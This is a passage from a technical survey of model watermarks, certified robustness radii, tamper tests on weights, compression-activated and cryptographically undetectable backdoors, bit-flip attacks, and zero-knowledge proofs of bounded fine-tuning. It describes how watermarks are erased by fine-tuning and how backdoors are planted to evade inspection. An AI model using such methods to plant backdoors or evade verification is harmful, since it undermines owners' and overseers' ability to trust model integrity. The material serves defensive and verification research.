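MarkTune, which Zhao and colleagues first released in December 2025, starts with a weak GaussMark key and then trains the model by reinforcement learning, with GaussMark's test score as the reward. A second term in the training objective maintains text quality by pulling the model towards human writing or a stronger model from the same family.

The table compares the two methods on 200-token responses. Detection rates are for a 1% false-alarm rate. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower is better.

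| Model and task | Unmarked perplexity | GaussMark detection | GaussMark perplexity | MarkTune detection | MarkTune perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, news | 4.92 | 78.8% | 5.16 | 96.4% | 5.04 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions | 2.67 | 73.4% | 2.83 | 94.2% | 2.78 |
| Llama2-7B, news | 6.55 | 71.2% | 6.78 | 98.2% | 6.75 |
| Llama2-7B, questions | 7.86 | 62.2% | 8.13 | 93.0% | 8.19 |

MarkTune detects far more watermarked text than GaussMark at about the same perplexity. The limit K ≥ z²/2 still applies, because it concerns distance from the original model, which perplexity does not measure. If the scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, the first row implies an average score of about 3.1 for GaussMark and 4.1 for MarkTune. The divergence must then be at least 4.9 for GaussMark and 8.5 for MarkTune, so MarkTune probably moves the text further from the original model,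 though in a direction that does less harm.

Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that the original model isn't perfect and that many different sets of weights produce equally good text. When they replaced the second term with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the method no longer did better than GaussMark at the same quality. The inequality explains why, since such a penalty works directly against the score.

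A watermark that starts with a higher score can also lose more of it before detection fails. Under LoRA fine-tuning, MarkTune's detection rate fell no faster than GaussMark's and was still substantial after 1,500 steps, while GaussMark's was not.

### Certified radii from random noise

None of these results gives a certified radius, but Bansal and colleagues proved one for image classifiers in 2022. Their watermark uses a *trigger set* of unusual images for which the owner has trained the model to give odd answers. A model that gives most of these answers is probably a copy.

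The method, *randomized smoothing*, tests for the watermark in noisy copies of the suspect model rather than in the model itself. The verifier makes 10,000 copies, adds independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to every weight of each copy, and measures the share of trigger images for which each copy gives the answer it was trained to give. The verifier reports the median of these shares.

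The median is useful because a weight change of a given size can move it only a limited amount. Moving the weights by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Two normal clouds with the same spread differ only along the line between their centres, however many weights there are. If an outcome has a probability of 15.9% in the first cloud, a shift of length σ can raise it to at most 50%. So if 84.1% of the copies now recognise at least half of the trigger images, the median will stay at half or more after any change shorter than σ. More generally, after a change of length r, the median will be no lower than the current percentile at Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

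The guarantee is useful only if the owner also adds noise during training, so that the noisy copies still give the trigger answers. The next table shows results for σ = 1 and trigger images with superimposed text. The last column shows how far a deliberate attack of each size could lower a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on ordinary images.

| Size of weight change | Certified trigger accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Certified trigger accuracy, MNIST digits | Ordinary accuracy after a deliberate attack |
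|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 85.8% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 95% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 47% | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 3% | 76.2% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 0% | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 0% | 56.1% |

More noise gives a larger radius. Raising σ to 1.2 increases the certified trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1 from 51% to 98%. Ordinary accuracy falls to 84.2%, compared with 86.0% for σ = 1 and 89.3% without the watermark.

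Ordinary training quickly moves the weights out of the certified region. In the first epoch, one pass through the training data, fine-tuning moved the CIFAR-10 model's weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate and by 19.9 at a rate ten times higher. Bansal and colleagues estimate that an attacker would escape the certified radius after 0.03 to 0.3 epochs, assuming the distance grows steadily. If the weights wander instead, the distance grows faster at first and the attacker escapes sooner.

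They defend the small radii by noting that a deliberate change of length 1.8 can reduce a CIFAR-10 model to 8.4% accuracy, no better than guessing, and conclude that certifying anything larger would be meaningless. This doesn't follow, because a larger ball contains both ruined models and fine-tuned models that work well, and a thief would choose one that works.

The mark often survived weight changes outside the certified region. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the smoothed test still found 100% of the trigger answers. Without added noise, the same models gave only 9% to 11% of them, about what guessing would give. Detection can therefore depend as much on how the verifier reads the mark as on the mark itself. The smoothed test was not always stronger, however. It fell to 0% on all three datasets when the model was trained to imitate the original's labels with an added penalty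 on the weights.

### IPCert

Jiang, Fang and Gong, in *IPCert*, a 2023 paper, smooth each trigger image separately. The noisy copies vote on the image's label, and the majority wins. If the winning label has probability p₁ among the copies and the runner-up has p₂, no weight change shorter than

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the winner. The certified matching rate at radius R is the share of trigger images that have the right winner and an r greater than R.

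Voting on each trigger image's label can certify a larger radius than taking the median of the copies' scores. Suppose each noisy copy gets 20% of the trigger images wrong, but a different 20% each time. Every copy, and therefore the median, scores 80%, but most copies still label each image correctly. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2, each image has a radius of 0.84σ. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, every trigger image kept its certified label up to a radius of 1.25. The median method could guarantee this only up to about 0.75.

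The number of copies limits the radius that the verifier can certify. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the verifier can be confident only that p₁ is at least about 0.9991, which gives a radius of 3.1σ. Jiang and colleagues found that 50 epochs of fine-tuning moved a marked CIFAR-10 model by 15.8. Certifying that distance with σ = 1 would take more than 10⁵⁶ copies that all agree. The limit is only about 0.031 for fingerprints, because the owner doesn't train the model to tolerate noise and the paper therefore sets σ to 0.01.

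The same paper shows that the length of a change is a poor guide to its effect on a mark. After that fine-tuning, the model still gave 61% of the trigger answers without smoothing, while the highest rate among 50 unrelated models was 15%. But when Jiang and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, a change of length 2, about an eighth as long as the fine-tuning, erased the mark almost completely and left ordinary accuracy largely intact.

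### The evidence left after a model is modified

*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2027), released in November 2026, measured this contrast in language models. The study used OpenStamp, a watermark that changes the matrix producing the token scores, or *logits*. The verifier keeps both the original and the marked model. For each token in a text, it computes the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the marked model to its probability under the original. The sum of these logarithms is the evidence, and the verifier declares a mark when the evidence reaches ln 100, about 4.6. On text from the original model, the exponential of the evidence averages exactly 1, so it reaches 100 at most 1% of the time.

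On text from the marked model, the average evidence per token is the KL divergence between the two models. Later changing the weights changes the logits and therefore the evidence. Shekhar and colleagues measure the change in the logits by its *span*, the largest change to any token's logit minus the smallest.

The most damaging change of a given span moves probability towards the tokens that carry the least evidence. Suppose the original model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, and the mark raises the logit of one by 1, which gives it a probability of 73%. The favoured token then carries evidence of 0.38 and the other −0.62, for an average of 0.111. Lowering the favoured token's logit by 0.27 halves this average. Lowering it by 0.51 brings the average to zero, because the text is then about equally close to both models, even though about half of the original shift remains.

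In the real models, with a mark of strength 1, the average span that could halve the evidence was 0.44 for Llama-2-7B and 0.36 for Mistral-7B. A small change to the output matrix can produce such a shift. If half of a 32,000-token vocabulary has to move and the internal state entering the matrix has length 100, the paper's formula gives a weight change of length 0.39. This weight change works for one internal state at a time, and a text involves many.

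The team then modified the marked models in three ordinary ways and tested texts of 64 tokens:

| Modification | Llama: average span | Llama: detection | Mistral: average span | Mistral: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.8% | 0 | 85.4% |
| 8-bit storage (INT8) | 1.78 | 94.8% | 1.07 | 86.0% |
| Pruning 30% of weights | 7.91 | 90.8% | 4.42 | 85.6% |
| 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning | 10.42 | 28.8% | 9.03 | 11.6% |

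Storing Llama's weights in INT8 shifted its logits by four times the amount that could halve the watermark evidence, yet detection didn't change. Pruning shifted them by 18 times that amount and lowered detection by four percentage points. Fine-tuning shifted them only a third more than pruning did, but detection collapsed.

The difference lies in the direction of the change. To first order, the evidence per token changes by the covariance between the logit shifts from the mark and those from the modification, taken over the tokens the marked model might choose. The shifts from rounding and pruning hardly correlate with the mark's, and they lowered the average evidence by at most 0.0103 per token, or 0.7 over the whole text. Fine-tuning Llama lowered it by 0.211 per token, close to the 0.216 predicted from the covariance. Over the whole text, that is a drop of 13.5, or three times the threshold.

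Fine-tuning probably correlates with the mark because both affect how well the model predicts ordinary text. The mark makes some tokens more common than they are in the training data, and fine-tuning corrects this even when nobody is trying to remove the mark. Fine-tuning also improved the models' predictions on the study's reference texts, so the attacker lost no quality by that measure. The team did not alter the matrix containing the mark during fine-tuning, so a verifier who could read it would have found it unchanged, even though most of the models' text no longer passed the test.

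Part of the loss comes from the threshold, which is strict enough to miss many marked texts when the evidence is weak. After fine-tuning, the evidence scores still separated marked text from original text, with an AUC of 0.975 for Llama and 0.930 for Mistral. If the scores were normal with equal spread, a threshold set for exactly 1% false alarms would detect about 67% of marked texts for Llama and 41% for Mistral. The threshold of ln 100 guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1% without assuming anything about the scores' distribution, and it produced no false alarms in 500 original texts per model.

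### How a valid bound can be empty

Shekhar and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the miss rate that holds with 95% confidence for all eight combinations of model and modification. The bound was 1.0 in every case. No miss rate can exceed 1.0, so the bound would hold even for a completely erased watermark.

The bound has the form

miss rate ≤ exp(C − λτ) + tolerance

Here τ is the threshold of 4.6, and λ is a negative number that the team chose from four candidates, settling on −0.1 every time. The tolerance is 1% or 2% and allows for future texts that are worse than any in the sample. To find C, the verifier samples texts from the modified model. At each token, it calculates the largest average of exp(λ × evidence) that any logit change with the measured span could produce. It adds up the logarithms of these averages for each text, and C is the highest total in the sample. With λ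 = −0.1, the bound falls below 1 only if C is below about −0.46.

Even the unmodified models fail this condition. With a span of zero, a text's total is roughly −0.09 times its expected evidence, so each of the 500 sampled texts would need expected evidence of more than about 5 to meet it. Some texts are too predictable for the mark to leave that much evidence. The team detected about 95% of Llama's texts, but C depends on the weakest text in the sample.

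For the modified models, the bound also has to allow for a change in the worst direction. For Llama over 64 tokens, the expected evidence under INT8 was 23.5 higher than it would have been after the worst change of the same span. For fine-tuning, the gap was 104. The threshold is only 4.6, so a bound that allows for losses this large cannot rule out a miss. To make the worst change, an attacker would need to know which tokens carry the least evidence, which they can't calculate directly without the original model.

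The team suggests larger samples as one way to find out when the bound becomes informative. A larger sample reduces the tolerance, but the tolerance is already at most 2%, and the highest total in a sample can only rise as the sample grows. Longer texts would help with the unmodified models, whose evidence keeps accumulating. They would probably not help with INT8, because at a span of 1.78 the worst change can make the expected evidence negative, and each additional token would then make the worst case worse.

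A tighter bound would have to limit both the span and the covariance with the mark. Shekhar and colleagues could measure both because they had every modified model. A verifier who sees only text would need another way to establish them.

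## What a limit on weight change says about behaviour

The owner of a model usually cares about its weights only because they determine its behaviour. To conclude from a tamper test that a model still behaves acceptably, a verifier needs four premises:

1. The test raised no alarm.
2. The test would have raised an alarm for any weight change larger than its guaranteed detection radius.
3. A weight change smaller than that radius cannot alter the model's behaviour in any way that matters.
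4. The reference model behaves acceptably.

The two-weight model from earlier shows how the argument can fail even when the radius is correct. With the probes (3, 4) and (0, 1) and a threshold of 0.1, the guaranteed detection radius was 0.169. A tamperer who adds 0.136 to w₁ and subtracts 0.098 from w₂ changes the two recorded answers by a combined 0.099, which doesn't trigger the alarm. But the answer to (4, −3), an input the verifier never sent, changes by 0.84.

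The radius does limit this movement. The answer to (4, −3) has a sensitivity of 5, so a weight change no longer than 0.169 can move it by at most 5 × 0.169, or about 0.85. To keep the movement below 0.1, the verifier would have to lower the threshold to about 0.012.

### What the absence of an alarm establishes

A test with a nonzero miss rate will pass some models changed beyond the radius. The share of passing models that have such a change can differ from the miss rate, because it also depends on how common tampering is. Suppose a test misses 5% of changes beyond the radius and flags 5% of untouched models. If one model in ten has a change beyond the radius and the rest are untouched, about 0.6% of the models that pass are tampered with. If half of all models have such a change, the share is 5%.

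The guarantee also covers only a stated class of changes. In a large model, a fixed set of probes usually has no finite detection radius over all directions, so passing the test does not limit how large the change could be. A pass is still direct evidence of how the model answers those probes. The verifier needs a limit on weight change only to draw conclusions about other inputs.

### Small changes with large effects

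Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, reversed the signs of a few carefully chosen weights by flipping one bit in each. Two flips removed 99.8% of the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Ten flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy of 43 of 48 classifiers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion weights, two flips reduced accuracy on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to zero.

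Random flips did far less damage. Even 100,000 of them often had little effect on an image classifier, and the Qwen model still had an accuracy of 70% after 27 random flips. The number of altered weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a change affects a model.

These changes are tiny by that count, but not necessarily in Euclidean length. Reversing the sign of a weight w moves it by 2|w|, so reversing two weights of size 0.5 makes a change of length 1.4, about 15 times as long as the pruning that changed the label in Evans and Tanner's ResNet18 experiment. A test based on Euclidean length could therefore detect some of these attacks while accepting shorter changes.

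Damage this severe is also easy to notice without a tamper test. The altered Qwen model repeated the same sentence over and over. Small changes with narrow effects are a bigger problem for a verifier. For example, Liu and Tsai's edits could change a model's next word through a single token's entry.

### Large changes with small effects

Quantization alters nearly every weight, but often has little effect on accuracy. Evans and Tanner stored four CIFAR-10 classifiers in 8 bits instead of 32, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.06 percentage points. With 4 bits, it fell by two to seven points. Reordering neurons, or applying another symmetry of the network, can change the weights even more without affecting the outputs.

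A model can keep a similar accuracy after its weights change and still give different answers, because it can lose some correct answers and gain others. In Hoque and colleagues' experiments, quantization changed the model's labels for 21% of ordinary images. Whether a change is harmless therefore depends on whether the owner cares about average accuracy or particular answers.

As in the earlier comparison of rounding and tampering, no single limit on length can separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

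### A guarantee for chosen inputs

A limit on the length of a weight change can still protect particular inputs. By the margin bound, no change shorter than γ/(√2 × L) can alter an input's label. The owner can calculate this protected radius for every input that matters, such as each image in a set of road signs. If the test's detection radius is smaller than all of these protected radii, any change the test is certain or likely to miss will leave those labels unaltered.

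For the ResNet18 image discussed earlier, the protected radius was about 0.0032. A test with 20 secret projections and a miss rate of one in a million has a detection radius of about 1.6 times its threshold, so the threshold would have to be about 0.002 for the two radii to match. This assumes that the verifier can calculate the projections that precisely and that the estimate of L is high enough.

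The owner can use the same method to show that most ordinary inputs are protected, without checking each one. Suppose the owner draws 3,000 inputs at random from ordinary traffic, and all of them have a protected radius larger than the detection radius. The owner can then be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs lack this protection. This result holds for every weight change within the detection radius, because an input's protected radius depends only on the reference model.

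A limit on weight change cannot guarantee unchanged behaviour on every possible input. If a classifier's scores vary continuously, any gradual transformation of a cat picture into a dog picture passes through an image where the top two scores are equal, and that image has a protected radius of zero. For a language model that always picks the top-scoring token, a 500-token response is guaranteed to stay the same only if all 500 choices are, so the response's protected radius is the smallest among those choices.

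Inputs that contain a backdoor's trigger may have small margins, but they don't appear in ordinary traffic, and the owner can't add them to the list without knowing the trigger.

### Compression thresholds for dormant backdoors

Evans and Tanner applied the margin bound to backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model. They trained image classifiers to ignore a white square in the corner of an image at full precision, but to assign any image with the square to the attacker's chosen class after compression. The results below are averages for CIFAR-10, and trigger success is the share of images with the square that the model assigned to that class.

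| Model and compression | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trigger success before | Trigger success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 8-bit weights | 92.6% | 92.3% | 24.4% | 99.6% |
| VGG16, 8-bit weights | 86.5% | 86.4% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| VGG16, 4-bit weights | 86.5% | 83.9% | 12.8% | 90.3% |
| ResNet18, 20% of weights pruned | 93.7% | 93.4% | 12.1% | 96.1% |
| ResNet18, last layer reduced from rank 10 to 8 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 98.4% |

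A success rate of about 10% probably means that the backdoor is dormant, since a tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to each class. Storing ResNet18's weights in 8 bits barely changed its accuracy but activated the backdoor almost completely. A change that is harmless to most models can therefore harm a model whose trainer prepared it for that change.

The margin bound gives a threshold below which compression cannot activate the backdoor for a given image. In the ResNet18 pruning experiment described earlier, this threshold was 10% of the weights, and the label changed at 17%. These percentages are fairly close, but the gap in Euclidean length was more than twentyfold because pruning removes the smallest weights first. Going from 10% to 17% made the weight change about 46 times as long.

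The threshold of 10% applies to one image and one trained network. Across repeated training runs of ResNet18, pruning 10% of the weights gave an average trigger success of 41%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. This means the backdoor worked almost every time in some runs and almost never in others. A user therefore can't treat 10% pruning as safe for ResNet18 in general.

For compression that reduces the rank of the last layer, Evans and Tanner derive an exact condition. The layer's matrix is a sum of components, each with a singular value σᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and an input direction vᵢ. Discarding some of these components reduces the margin between the top class t and its closest rival p by

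Σ σᵢ × (uᵢ,t − uᵢ,p) × (vᵢ · z)

where the sum covers the discarded components and z is the list of numbers entering the layer. The rival overtakes the top class when this reduction exceeds the original margin.

Suppose compression discards one component with σ = 0.5, the difference between its two class entries is 1, and vᵢ · z is 3. The margin then falls by 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 1.5. The weight change has length 0.5, so if z has length 5, the margin bound limits the fall only to √2 × 5 × 0.5, or about 3.5. For another image with vᵢ · z = 0, the same compression does not change the margin. The exact condition is tighter than the bound because it uses the direction of the weight change as well as its length.

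For the language model Phi-2, whose full rank in these tests was 2,560, the margin bound predicted no change in output down to a rank of about 2,100. The less formal linear approximation predicted no change down to about 1,900. Both figures apply only to the validation examples that Evans and Tanner considered. In a separate attack on Phi-2, the trigger worked 45.5% of the time at full rank, so the backdoor was not fully dormant even then. The trigger worked 68% of the time at rank 1,800 and 86% at rank 1,500. These tests skipped the ranks between 2,560 and 1,800, so they do not show how tight the predictions were.

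Calculating any of these thresholds requires an input that contains the trigger, because the margin and the sensitivity both depend on the input. Evans and Tanner could calculate them because they had planted the backdoors themselves. A user who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't calculate the threshold that would keep the backdoor dormant.

### When the reference itself contains a backdoor

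A detection radius is measured from a reference model, so it gives no protection if that model is already compromised. An exact copy of a backdoored reference model has zero weight change and passes even a cryptographic hash check.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it can be infeasible for the owner to find a backdoor by inspecting the reference. Their first result is that a dishonest trainer can make a backdoored version of any model so that no one who can only query the two models, with realistic computing power, can find an input on which they differ. The proof requires a secure digital signature scheme.

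The paper's second result holds even when the verifier can see all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simpler kinds of model. One uses *random Fourier features*, which transform the inputs with randomly chosen waves before learning begins. The other is a ReLU network with random hidden weights. In both cases, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from one without a backdoor, provided certain mathematical problems are hard.

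Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger form of undetectability for a large class of deep feedforward networks. The distributions of backdoored and honestly trained models are close in total variation distance, even when all the weights are visible. If that distance were 0.01, even a test with unlimited computing power would have a balanced accuracy of at most 50.5%, barely better than guessing.

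This backdoor, unlike the white square in the compression experiments, lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that produces an unusually similar output. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no one without the backdoor can find such inputs in polynomial time if a problem called *learning with errors* (LWE) is hard.

LWE is the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from many linear equations whose results contain small random errors. No one has proved it hard, but no one knows an efficient algorithm for it. ML-KEM, a standard NIST published in 2024 for exchanging encryption keys, relies on a structured version of LWE. The random-feature result of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on a close relative, *continuous LWE*. Their result for random ReLU networks instead assumes that it is hard to detect a sparse pattern hidden in random data. That assumption has had less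 practical scrutiny because widely used encryption doesn't depend on it. Their result for query access requires only that at least one secure signature scheme exists, so breaking a particular scheme would not refute it.

If there were an efficient algorithm for LWE, the backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues would still be undetectable, but there would no longer be a proof that only the trainer could exploit them. An efficient algorithm for continuous LWE would remove the proof that the backdoor in the random-feature models of Goldwasser and colleagues is undetectable.

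These theorems show that a dishonest trainer can plant such backdoors, though not how common they are. Inspecting the weights therefore can't always establish that a reference is trustworthy, so the owner also needs evidence about how the trainer produced it.

### Proofs that an update stays within a limit

A company that fine-tunes a trusted reference model may still want to keep the new weights secret. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes a way for the company to prove that the update stays within an agreed limit. The company publishes *commitments*, which fix the values of the original and fine-tuned weights without revealing them. It then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which is meant to convince a verifier that the limit holds without revealing anything else about the weights.

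The method covers three kinds of limit:

- **Length.** The company adds up all the weight changes with random plus and minus signs. It does this several times and proves that no total exceeds a threshold.
- **Rank.** The company writes the update as a sum of at most r simple matrices, and a check at a random point compares the two sides. For matrices of up to 4,096 × 4,096, the chance that a false claim passes is below 2⁻²⁴³.
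- **Number of changed weights.** The company commits to a list of changes, and random sums test whether any other weight has moved.

Shang and colleagues tested the system on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with LoRA:

| Part of the model | Limit | Proof size | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 attention matrices | Rank 8 | 106 KB | 1.4 minutes |
| 24 feedforward matrices | Length 3.0 each | 1.6 MB | 4.6 minutes |
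| Token embedding | 200 changed entries | 30 KB | 12.4 seconds |

The complete proof is 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the full list of weight changes. Producing it took 6.2 minutes on one processor core, and checking it took 10.5 milliseconds. The prototype simulates some of the cryptography, so the times for a finished system could differ. A general-purpose proof system took about 11 hours to prove a length limit for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, while the new method took 19 seconds.

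The length proof is much weaker than Shang and colleagues suggest. With 40 random sums and an error rate of 0.5%, the stated threshold is about 4.4 times the permitted length ε. A change of length 1.5ε spread over many weights produces sums with a standard deviation of 1.5ε, so each sum has a 0.3% chance of exceeding the threshold. The chance that at least one of the 40 exceeds it is about 13%. They report rejecting 498 of 500 such changes, or 99.6%, which the stated threshold cannot explain.

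The error is in the proof of soundness, which uses an upper limit on the chance that a sum is large as an upper limit on the chance that the sum is small. With the stated threshold, a widely spread change has to reach about 2.9ε before the test rejects it 99.5% of the time. A change to a single weight is even harder to catch. Random signs don't alter its size, so every sum has the same absolute value as the change, and the test never rejects such a change if it is smaller than 4.4ε.

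Adding up the squares of the 40 sums would work better, for much the same reason that the sum of squares detected widespread changes well earlier. If the threshold rejects a widely spread change of length ε only 0.5% of the time, this version would reject one of length 1.5ε about 88% of the time. It would also reject any single-weight change larger than about 1.3ε.

The rank and sparsity proofs don't have this problem, but those limits barely constrain behaviour. Reversing the sign of one weight changes one matrix entry, which is a rank-1 update. The two flips that disabled Qwen3-30B-A3B affected different matrices, so they would satisfy a rank limit of 8 and a limit of 200 changed entries. Even a correctly enforced length limit of 3.0 permits reversing the sign of any single weight of size up to 1.5.

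A rank limit also allows more targeted changes. Evans and Tanner show that, if an exact solution exists, the smallest single-layer update that changes the outputs for k inputs and preserves the others has rank at most k. A rank limit of 8 can therefore allow an update that changes a model's answers to eight chosen inputs.

Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs constrain "how parameters change, not how the model behaves". They note that a limit on the length of a weight change, combined with a Lipschitz constant, does limit the change in outputs, but that this bound can be very loose. If a network had the sensitivity of 564 estimated for ResNet18, the bound would allow a change of length 3.0 to move its scores by almost 1,700, compared with a margin of 2.55 for the image in that experiment. The proofs also assume a trusted base model, so an updated model can satisfy every limit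 and still inherit a backdoor from the base model.

*VeriLoRA* (2026) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a company did LoRA fine-tuning correctly. Checking a computation only approximately has its own risks. In *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, Zamir (2026) proves that any ReLU network has an equivalent version in which errors small enough to pass a check at every layer can still move the final output to any value within a chosen range.
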